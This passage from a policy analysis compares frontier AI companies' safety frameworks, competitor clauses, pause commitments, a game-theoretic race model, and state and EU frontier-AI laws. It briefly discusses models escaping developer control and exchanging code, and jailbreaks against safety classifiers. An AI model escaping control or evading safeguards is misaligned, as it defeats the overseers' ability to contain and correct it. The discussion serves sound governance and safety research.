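The result depends on how many attackers would switch. In the table, the rest use only A-4.

| Attackers who would switch to D's model | Total risk if A keeps its filters | Total risk if A drops them | Risk added by dropping them |
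|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 in a million | 200 in a million | 0 |
| 95% | 190.5 | 200 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 181 | 200 | 19 |
| 70% | 143 | 200 | 57 |

With a tolerance of 10 in a million for added risk, A could drop its filters only if it were confident that about 95% of attackers would switch. Williams and colleagues think switching is usually easy, but they give reasons why some attackers wouldn't switch. They might not know that D's model is more dangerous, or might stick with a better-known one. If D's model is open-weight, they might lack the equipment or skill to run it.

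The two models might also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if one is better at planning an attack and the other at fixing mistakes in the laboratory. If using both doubled an attacker's chance of success, dropping A's filters would raise the total from about 210 in a million to 400, even if every attacker could use D's model. Williams and colleagues think it likely that different models would sometimes complement each other in this way.

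### Risks that add up

The argument fails for accidents, because people don't seek them out. Suppose Company A's model A-4 has 50 million users and each year gives seriously harmful health advice to one in a million of them, or 50 people. Company D's model has 10 million users and harms three in a million, or 30 people. If A relaxes its safeguards to D's level, it will harm 150 people instead of 50. The total rises from 80 to 180, and the availability of D's model doesn't offset any of that increase.

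Loss of control works similarly. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control. A second such model roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, and several escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

The marginal-risk argument is therefore stronger for weapons than for loss of control, which is one of the main dangers behind Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. If a company might lose control of a model, it can't justify going ahead by pointing out that a rival might lose control of one too. It has to rely on the claim about influence.

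### What a company can know about its rivals

Before Company A drops a safeguard because of Company D, it must show that D's model is as dangerous as A-4, that D's safeguards are weaker, and that following D would leave total risk roughly unchanged. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably show any of this.

Judging a model's abilities is hard even for the company that built it, as Anthropic found before it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. To judge a rival's model, a company would have to rely partly on press releases and published test scores, which may overstate the model's abilities. Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside, because companies keep some of them secret and some have no visible effect on a model's answers. The likely mistakes are to overrate the rival's model and underrate its safeguards, and both would give the company a reason to spend less on safety.

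Companies have some ways to reduce this ignorance. Williams and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked together on evaluations. Open-weight models are easier to assess because anyone can download and test them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let a company make comparisons with open models when deciding how well to protect its weights, but it leaves unclear whether the company may use such comparisons to decide on other safeguards.

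Karnofsky agrees that companies know very little about their competitors' safeguards, or even about the abilities of models that competitors use only internally. He sees this as a reason not to promise much. If Anthropic had to pause whenever it lacked evidence that its rivals were careful, it could be forced into a very damaging pause that nobody thought was a good idea. Williams and colleagues see the same ignorance as a reason not to lower safeguards. A company could accept both positions by keeping its existing safeguards without promising more, which is roughly what Anthropic has done with its ASL-3 protections.

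### Whether the least careful company sets the level

Under a rule like OpenAI's, a careless company affects what others may do only if its model is capable enough. If it is, the others may weaken their safeguards towards its level. If D's filters let through 60% of attempts, A could go from letting through 5% to 50% and remain "more protective", and B could let through 55%. If Company E then released an equally capable model that let through 80%, A and B could weaken their safeguards again.

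OpenAI's requirement that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase is supposed to prevent this slide. But if attackers switch freely between models, no step increases the risk, because the worst model has already raised it that high. One could reply that the slide then does no harm.

Dropping the filters does harm later if D's model becomes unavailable. Suppose a regulator forces D to withdraw its unfiltered model. If A has kept its filters, which made no difference while D's model was available, the total risk falls from 200 in a million to 10. If A has dropped them, the risk stays at 200. The case for keeping A's filters is weaker when D's model is open-weight, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

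Small increases can also accumulate. Imagine that the industry's total risk is 40 in a million and that five companies each relax one safeguard a year, with each change adding 4 in a million. No single change raises the existing total by more than a tenth, so each company can call its own contribution small. After three years, the total is 100 in a million. None of OpenAI's conditions limits the sum of such changes. A fixed baseline would limit it, because each company would have to count all the risk added since the first year.

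Williams and colleagues call both a sudden race to the bottom and this slower drift plausible, but give no example of a company using its clause to lower a safeguard. They also doubt that a court would accept the reasoning. In their analogy, a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

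A capable but careless rival can lead OpenAI to lower its safeguards, but the effect on Anthropic is different. Anthropic has promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever others do, so under the current policy a rival's carelessness can't weaken them. But its promise to match careful competitors applies only when all of them are careful, so one careless rival can keep the stronger recommendations from becoming binding.

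A relative standard doesn't have to let a dangerous newcomer lower the bar for everyone else. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards is similar, though it doesn't oblige the company to delay.

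### Slowing down alone, a little

Anthropic has since tested its own argument on a small scale. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement of AI models. Amodei's second essay, in November, still described stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop more powerful AI first, but it announced some steps that Anthropic would take without waiting for anyone else.

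Anthropic announced a delay of about six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes it as a delay to the release of the company's next model and reports that Amodei could extend it if safety and security hadn't progressed enough by January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, instead reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve later models.

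Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will wait two weeks on its own but would accept the longer wait if everyone had to, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much Amodei thinks competition should count. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the shorter wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when only stopping would be safe.

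Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. A six-week delay is probably too short to prove him wrong, but it shows that a company can choose something between racing and stopping, and that it can delay briefly without losing its place at the front.

Whether a company's long pause would make the world less safe depends on how its rivals would respond. Suppose the yearly chance of losing control of a model is 1% at Company A, 3% at B and 5% at C, and that these risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them loses control is about 8.8%. If A stops and nothing else changes, it falls to about 7.9%. A's pause would do more harm than good only if its absence raised the combined risk from B and C by nearly a percentage point. That could happen if they had been copying A's safeguards, or had been careful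 because customers could otherwise go to A. If they were already taking as little care as they could, A's absence would give them little room to get worse.

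## The view that a careful company raises the standard of the rest

Company A's presence at the frontier makes the world safer only if it changes how its rivals behave. In the last example, A had a 1% chance each year of losing control of a model. If A's influence led Company B to cut its own chance from 3% to 2%, that reduction would roughly cancel out the risk that A adds.

A careful company might raise the standard of the rest through what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic lists this race among the original aims of its 2023 policy. The company hoped that announcing the policy would encourage other companies to introduce similar ones, which might later become industry standards or shape laws.

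Other companies did introduce similar policies, but that isn't enough to show that Anthropic caused it, because they might have done so anyway.

### The steps from one company's practice to another's

Suppose Company A installs filters on A-4 that it wouldn't have built without its policy. It keeps its customers and stays at the front of the field, so rivals can see that a company can use the filters and remain competitive. Company B then starts to lose out by not having them, as engineers turn down its job offers, a hospital chain signs with A instead, or an official asks why B can't do what A does. B installs filters that work about as well as A's, and keeps them even when they become inconvenient.

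The process can break down at any of these points, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A adopts a practice because of its policy | Staff changed their priorities, or the safeguard would otherwise have come later or been weaker |
| The practice proves affordable | Published costs, and no lasting loss of customers or speed |
| Somebody presses B to match it | Recruits, customers, investors or officials who act on the difference between A and B |
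| B matches it because of A | B credits A, or copies details that no law or shared adviser asked for |
| B keeps it | The practice survives once it costs B time or money |

Pressure from customers doesn't always favour safety. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. xAI has committed to military work "without ideological constraints".

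### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

Anthropic's work to prevent jailbreaks is the best-documented example of a policy changing what a company does. Jailbreaks are techniques that trick a model into giving help its developer meant to block. To meet its own standard for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that researchers prioritized this work largely because of the policy.

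Once the classifiers had been invented, other teams had to build them into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap, and deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked. Somebody had to decide who deserved an exemption, and partners who offer the models on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Many of the people involved were busy with other things and had their own ideas about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal supported by the company's leaders, some teams would have done their part and others wouldn't, leaving the models easy to jailbreak.

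Having to explain the safeguards in public also helped. Anthropic published a report on them in May 2025, and Karnofsky has often seen colleagues point out that if they changed how a classifier worked, they would have to explain why in the next update.

His account is detailed and plausible, but he worked on the policy and can't know what Anthropic would have done without it. A commenter on his post doubts that the work achieved much, estimating that someone can jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of effort, which would barely delay a person building a biological weapon. The commenter had spent only about five hours on the question and said they might be wrong. Both could be right, because the policy may have made Anthropic try much harder without making its models hard enough to jailbreak.

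Karnofsky is less sure that the policy improved security. Anthropic's staff concentrated on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave the company's network, and he worries that they neglected more ordinary precautions. A rival that copied Anthropic might neglect them too.

Anthropic says it put these protections in place at a reasonable cost. It adds that some other companies have since installed similar classifiers for biological weapons, though it doesn't name them.

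### What other companies copied

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. That understates the gap for Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis by a GovAI researcher, describes the company as the third frontier company to adopt a framework, in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic.

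The most direct evidence of copying is in two footnotes to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In one, OpenAI writes that its use of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports "parallels" Anthropic's updated policy. Staff write these reports to show what a model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews them before release. The Seoul commitments did not include producing this pair of reports, so OpenAI most likely followed Anthropic's example.

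In the other footnote, OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Meta looks for risks that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible without this kind of AI, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI uses close versions of all four and adds that a risk must be measurable. Meta was only sixth in the Institute's Index as late as winter 2025, so companies evidently borrow from rivals that aren't especially careful.

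Borrowing doesn't always make a framework stricter, either. OpenAI moved the risks of AI persuasion, such as political manipulation, out of its framework after deciding they didn't meet its new criteria. Fortune (2025) described this as a change from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration. Five months later, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

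Officials have also copied the idea. California, New York and the drafters of the EU's code of practice now expect frontier companies to publish frameworks, and Anthropic says that voluntary standards like its own helped to inform these rules. Karnofsky agrees that much of the most promising legislation amounts to requiring companies to have such a policy. But he doesn't think any government has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards, or a pause under defined conditions. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, so they find it much easier to require something companies already do. If he is right, a careful company can help most by making a safeguard easy enough to adopt that a government can require it of everyone.

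### Summits, deadlines and shared advice

Companies can also have similar frameworks because they are responding to the same events. Karnofsky and METR promoted the idea, so two companies' frameworks may be similar because both companies took METR's advice.

The timing of Google DeepMind's frameworks suggests that the summits prompted them. The first came out the week before the Seoul summit. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the framework contained no commitments and hoped that the company had been rushing to publish something in time. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that the second version appeared the week before the Paris summit, which was the deadline the companies had accepted in Seoul. Google DeepMind (2025) called the Seoul commitments an important step towards common standards. The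 current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), credits "the broader conversation" about such frameworks.

More recently, the law has strongly influenced several companies at once. Anthropic had a separate compliance framework by February 2026, and OpenAI (2026) published one in May that explains how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Meta's April framework covers staff reports of any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. This is almost exactly the wording of California's law, and Meta very likely took it from there.

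These causes aren't fully separate from the race to the top. If Anthropic's example helped produce the Seoul commitments and the laws, it indirectly influenced companies that were only meeting a deadline. But a company has little reason to do more than the minimum if it publishes a framework because it has to, and it might have faced a similar requirement even if no company had gone first.

### How four companies weakened their pause commitments

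The strongest evidence against the race to the top is the Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned their pause commitments over about fourteen months.

| Company | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | If safeguards weren't ready, its response "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold. In 2024 it had said that it "would" do this or add other protocols. |
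| OpenAI | April 2025 | It added its competitor clause. It still promised to halt development of models at its highest danger level, "Critical", until it had specified adequate safeguards. |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | It replaced its promise to pause with promises that depend on its lead and on how careful its rivals are. |
| Meta | Probably April 2026 | The Index's reviewers found that it had retreated on pausing. It published a new framework that month. |

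The four changes differ in size. Google DeepMind had left itself a way out from the start, because the "other protocols" could be as modest as more precise tests. OpenAI weakened its commitment but retained the promise to halt at the Critical level. Anthropic had promised more than the others, which is partly why it gave up the most.

One of the Index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But Google DeepMind and OpenAI had loosened their commitments about a year earlier, so Anthropic's retreat doesn't explain those changes.

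The exception for careless rivals that Anthropic broadened in October 2024 might still have influenced OpenAI. The conditions in OpenAI's competitor clause resemble those of the exception, and OpenAI took the idea of the two reports from a later version of the same Anthropic policy. But OpenAI doesn't credit Anthropic for the clause. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also didn't point to a particular rival's weaker pledge when they loosened their own. Meta's new framework came six weeks after Anthropic's, which is consistent with imitation, but legal deadlines were also approaching.

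Commercial pressure could explain all four changes even if no company copied another. A promise to pause is easy to keep while models are far from the threshold, and much harder as they approach it. The reasons Anthropic gave for its change, such as ambiguous tests and a political climate hostile to regulation, apply just as well to its competitors.

Karnofsky wouldn't count these retreats as a failure of the original plan, because he says a voluntary pause was never one of its core goals. But they show a weakness in the race to the top. A company can win praise and recruits on the day it announces a pledge, but it has to give something up only when a model gets close to the threshold. Until then, a rival can make the same pledge while giving up almost nothing. Karnofsky himself expects that a company that made such a commitment just to look good would abandon it as soon as it got in the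 way.

He used to think that companies would compete over the text of their policies, and that better text would lead to better conduct. He now expects some companies to do good things because their employees believe in them, and the rest to come under pressure to match whatever outsiders can see.

### Companies that did not follow, and one that improved

xAI shows why the text is a poor thing to compete over. In August 2025 it published a framework with numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, which is more than most of its rivals offer. But xAI didn't say which safeguards would follow if a model crossed a threshold, and it argued that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a test had identified. The Index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh.

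DeepSeek has no framework of its own, though it has signed a set of Chinese industry commitments. It answers to Chinese regulators. The officials and recruits who might press OpenAI to match Anthropic have little influence over it, so the race to the top may not affect DeepSeek.

Mistral came last in the Index even though it signed the Seoul commitments and is based in the European Union, which has some of the world's strictest AI rules. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies with open-weight models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. If its customers prefer to control the model themselves, they have little reason to demand that Mistral copy Anthropic's safeguards.

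The Institute graded eight of the nine companies in both winter 2025 and summer 2026. Meta's grade rose, four companies' grades fell and three stayed the same. One would expect grades to rise in a race to the top, but the Institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so some grades may have fallen because the test became broader.

Meta's grade rose only from a D to a D+, but its practices did improve. It ran more tests, both internally and with outsiders, described its threat models in more detail and began to address loss of control. Over roughly the same period, it weakened its position on pausing. Its rivals' example and the legal deadlines may have helped bring about the improvements, but Meta could make all of them without delaying a product for long, whereas a pause would have meant a long delay.

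### Copying what a company does

Karnofsky hopes rivals will now feel pressure to match Anthropic's Risk Reports, which anyone can read and compare. Google DeepMind hadn't adopted them in its April 2026 framework, two months after Anthropic introduced them, and the GovAI analysis suggested it should. The company had made other improvements, though, raising its security standard to cover insiders and well-resourced criminals and setting new thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

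OpenAI provides an example of a greater sacrifice. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It cited the evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face.

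Anthropic's six-week delay followed in November. If one company copied the other, Anthropic copied OpenAI, even though OpenAI ranked lower in the Index and had weakened its pledge the year before. But each company had strong new models of its own to worry about, so they may have slowed down independently.

OpenAI's slowdown gave its rivals some information about how much slowing down sets a company back. The company reported that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. By 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, the company was already describing the safeguards for the model's release. Rivals now know that a frontier company stopped part of its training for two weeks and was soon ready to launch again,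 but they still have no example of how much a pause of several months would set a company back.

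## The view that the bar must be set for all companies at once

People who want a common bar argue that a pause of several months would set a company back much less if its competitors had to pause too. Four companies weakened their pause commitments within about fourteen months, which suggests that competition would weaken almost any company's promise. On this view, a law or an agreement that the companies can enforce on each other has to reduce what every company gains by cutting corners.

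### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

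A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is 1, dropping every precaution gains a team as much as going from the least capable team possible to the most capable.

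In an example with two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start at full safety (s = 1). If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. But it also takes on a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of winning without a disaster by half a point. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut. The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until s is 0.5. At that level, the winner's AI is as likely to cause a disaster as to work, so a win is worth only half as much, and a further cut would lose as much as it gains.

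Neither team can do better by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. For n teams, the equilibrium level of safety is µ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety.

The race leaves both teams worse off. Each team wins half the time either way, but its average payoff falls from 0.5 at full safety to 0.25 at the equilibrium. A rule that held both teams at full safety would double each team's average payoff without favouring either.

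Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
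| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

This race is more dangerous with more rivals, and safer when there is less enmity between them or when skill matters more than risk-taking. Surprisingly, it is also more dangerous when all the teams know each other's capabilities. In that case, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e, so at e = 1 a leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1.

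The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that the winner takes everything, the race happens once, and no customer or court punishes a careless team. Real frontier companies sell competing models at the same time and release new ones every few months, and the company in fifth place could cause a disaster. But the basic trap needs fewer assumptions, and can arise wherever skimping on safety helps a company get ahead and getting ahead is worth a lot.

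### When companies could cooperate anyway

Drug companies also gain by being first to market, yet they don't generally race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, suggested in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. But they didn't think a race to the bottom was inevitable, because companies' choices depend on incentives that people can change.

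Suppose Companies A and B each get 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it gets 12 and the careful one gets 0. Each company then does better by being careless, whatever the other does, so trusting each other won't make them careful. Suppose a regulator fines carelessness by 3. A careless company then gets 9 against a careful rival and 1 against a careless one, so A does better by being careful if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If the fine is 5, A does better by being careful whatever it expects of B.

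The fine is only one way to change the result. Askell and colleagues argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more, when they gain more from everyone being careful, or when they lose less by being careful alone. Repeated dealings help, because a company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later. This deterrent weakens if AI improves so fast that one company could pull decisively ahead, since that company might not need its rivals' cooperation again.

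Voluntary schemes in other industries have had mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare a programme run by the US chemical industry with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear companies inspect plants and share good practice. Researchers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties.

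Karnofsky's claim that some AI companies would rather race than slow down together is a more serious problem. In the example, it would mean B gets more than 10 when both companies are careless. B would then have no reason to want an agreement, and only an outside penalty would change its behaviour.

### What the laws require

California was the first US state to make frameworks compulsory. Its law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's guide *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The main duties in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds,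 safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and dangers from models used only internally. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York and Illinois have passed laws with nearly the same list. New York's RAISE Act, amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new state office will be able to write further rules.

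Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the company and requires the company to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

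Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, or by satisfying the European Commission in some other way. Meta declined to sign when the Code appeared, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter requires a framework covering at least cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

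| Law | When it applies | Outside check | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | No compulsory audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | No compulsory audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
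| EU, AI Act and Code | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Outside evaluators for signatories, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of that revenue. The European maximum would be $300 million.

### Keeping a promise and meeting a standard

The American laws require a company to keep its own promises but largely let it decide what to promise. Suppose Company A's framework allows its filters to let through at most 5% of attempts to get help with a weapon, but A releases a model that lets through 20%. California can fine A, because the state's penalties cover a company's failure to follow its own framework, as Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) explains. Company C's framework allows 90%, and its model lets through 85%. C has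 kept its promise, although its filters let through attempts at more than four times A's rate.

An audit doesn't remove this difference. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the Illinois audits as checks that companies comply with "their own standards", so an auditor could find A in violation and pass C.

New York came closer to requiring companies to meet a level of safety. The act its governor signed in December 2025 prohibited deployments that pose a risk of critical harm, according to the summary in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. She signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and in March 2026 an amendment replaced it with a text modelled on California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%. They had been $10 million for a first violation and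 $30 million for each later one. New York had earlier dropped an audit requirement, after what the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

The EU Code goes further than the state laws because a signatory may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The signatory still chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify them to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It could therefore act against Company C for having a dangerous model, even if C had fully followed its own framework.

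A company can invoke a competitor clause in its framework and still comply with California's law. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document, as Anthropic does, which makes it less clear that the state could fine it for breaking them.

### When the law compares one model with another

Some of these laws also use relative standards. Under the EU Code, a company's framework should be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines by the forefront of research and practice. A method that was good enough in 2025 might fall short in 2027 because another company has found a better one. The EU standard therefore rises with the best practice in the industry, whereas OpenAI's competitor clause allows the company to lower its standard when a rival is careless. But if no company has found a way to protect model weights from state-backed thieves, a company can meet the EU standard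 and still be vulnerable to them.

The Code also lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, a signatory may skip independent outside evaluation of such a model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, within a small margin, and the company must know of no difference between the two that would add risk.

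If the reference model is poorly protected, this comparison could spread the weakness. Suppose Company A compares a new, smaller model with A-4. Everyone believes A-4's filters let through 5% of attempts, but an undiscovered trick gets through 60% of the time. The new model has the same filters and flaw, and Company A has skipped the outside evaluation that might have found it.

The Code guards against the more obvious version of this problem. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through a full risk assessment. The company must also know enough about how the model works and its safeguards, and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Company A couldn't choose Company D's unfiltered model, because everyone knows it has no filters. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another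 or do the full assessment. The exception for older models is the weak point, because some never went through an assessment under the Code.

A badly protected rival matters more for security. The Code waives its security commitment for any model that is less capable than an open-weight model. This makes sense because a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. The reasoning is less convincing if the free model is better overall but the protected one is better at biology.

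California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if they can get it from "a source other than a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose AI model. If D's chatbot starts giving out instructions for a pathogen, A can't use that to argue that the same instructions from A-4 no longer count. New York and Illinois copied the wording. At least in the legal definition, it stops rivals' releases from shifting the baseline, as they can under Meta's "uniquely enable" test.

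### Agreements between companies

Companies could also set a common bar themselves. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if it came close to building human-level general AI before OpenAI did. Askell and colleagues cite this promise as a way to avoid a harmful race, though it depends on OpenAI's judgment of whether a rival fits that description.

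In 2026, people at several levels of the industry, including Gao, Amodei and Karnofsky, gave at least some support to slowing down if others did the same. They give up little by offering this support while others have not slowed down, but it suggests that some of the people involved would prefer a slower race.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could become. The limits would loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew, and companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each one (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab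 should be willing to commit to this.

To set a shared limit, companies need to agree on how to measure models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, taken before the later stages of training. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model might have a perplexity of 6. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

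Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures to start the process, and admitted that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic responded with its own figures on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, welcomed shared measures but thought that loss alone would make a poor limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which it doesn't measure.

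*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, by Ivanov, offers some evidence of how much progress a limit would miss. It estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models did overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a cap would reduce a 10-point annual rise in capability scores to about 5 points. Ivanov doubts that the result will transfer neatly to the leading companies' closed models. A cap would also give companies more reason to improve the later stages of training, so the true slowdown could be smaller.

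The exchange of figures is a small example of the trust-building that Askell and colleagues recommend, in which one company takes a risk and another responds in kind. But in the race model, sharing information can raise the chance of disaster when teams are hostile (from 33% to 42% in the last row of the table), though it can lower the chance when they are less hostile (from 56% to 42% in the row above). Publishing loss curves is therefore a better idea if the companies also make progress on an agreement. By 4 December, OpenAI and Anthropic had exchanged data and criticism but had announced no common limit.

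Competition law could also be an obstacle. A joint pause, like a price-fixing cartel, involves rivals agreeing to hold something back from customers, though for very different reasons. If a government required the pause, that would remove most of this problem.

### Rules that arrive late

Laws take time, and lawmakers often weaken them along the way. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes its successor, SB 53, as much narrower and "very light-touch". In Illinois, the duty to commission audits begins in January 2028, more than four years after Anthropic introduced the first safety framework. By contrast, in 2026 OpenAI described the safeguards for Astra's release less than a month after suspecting that Astra had reached the company's highest danger level.

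Numbers in a statute can also become outdated. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. A company as large as Anthropic may still have duties because of its biggest models, but the threshold could exclude some of the models lawmakers meant to cover.

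### Companies and countries outside the rules

Lawyers disagree about how uneven the American rules are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a national standard in practice, because the big developers operate in all of them. Levi and colleagues call the state laws a patchwork. The federal government might undo some of these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard".

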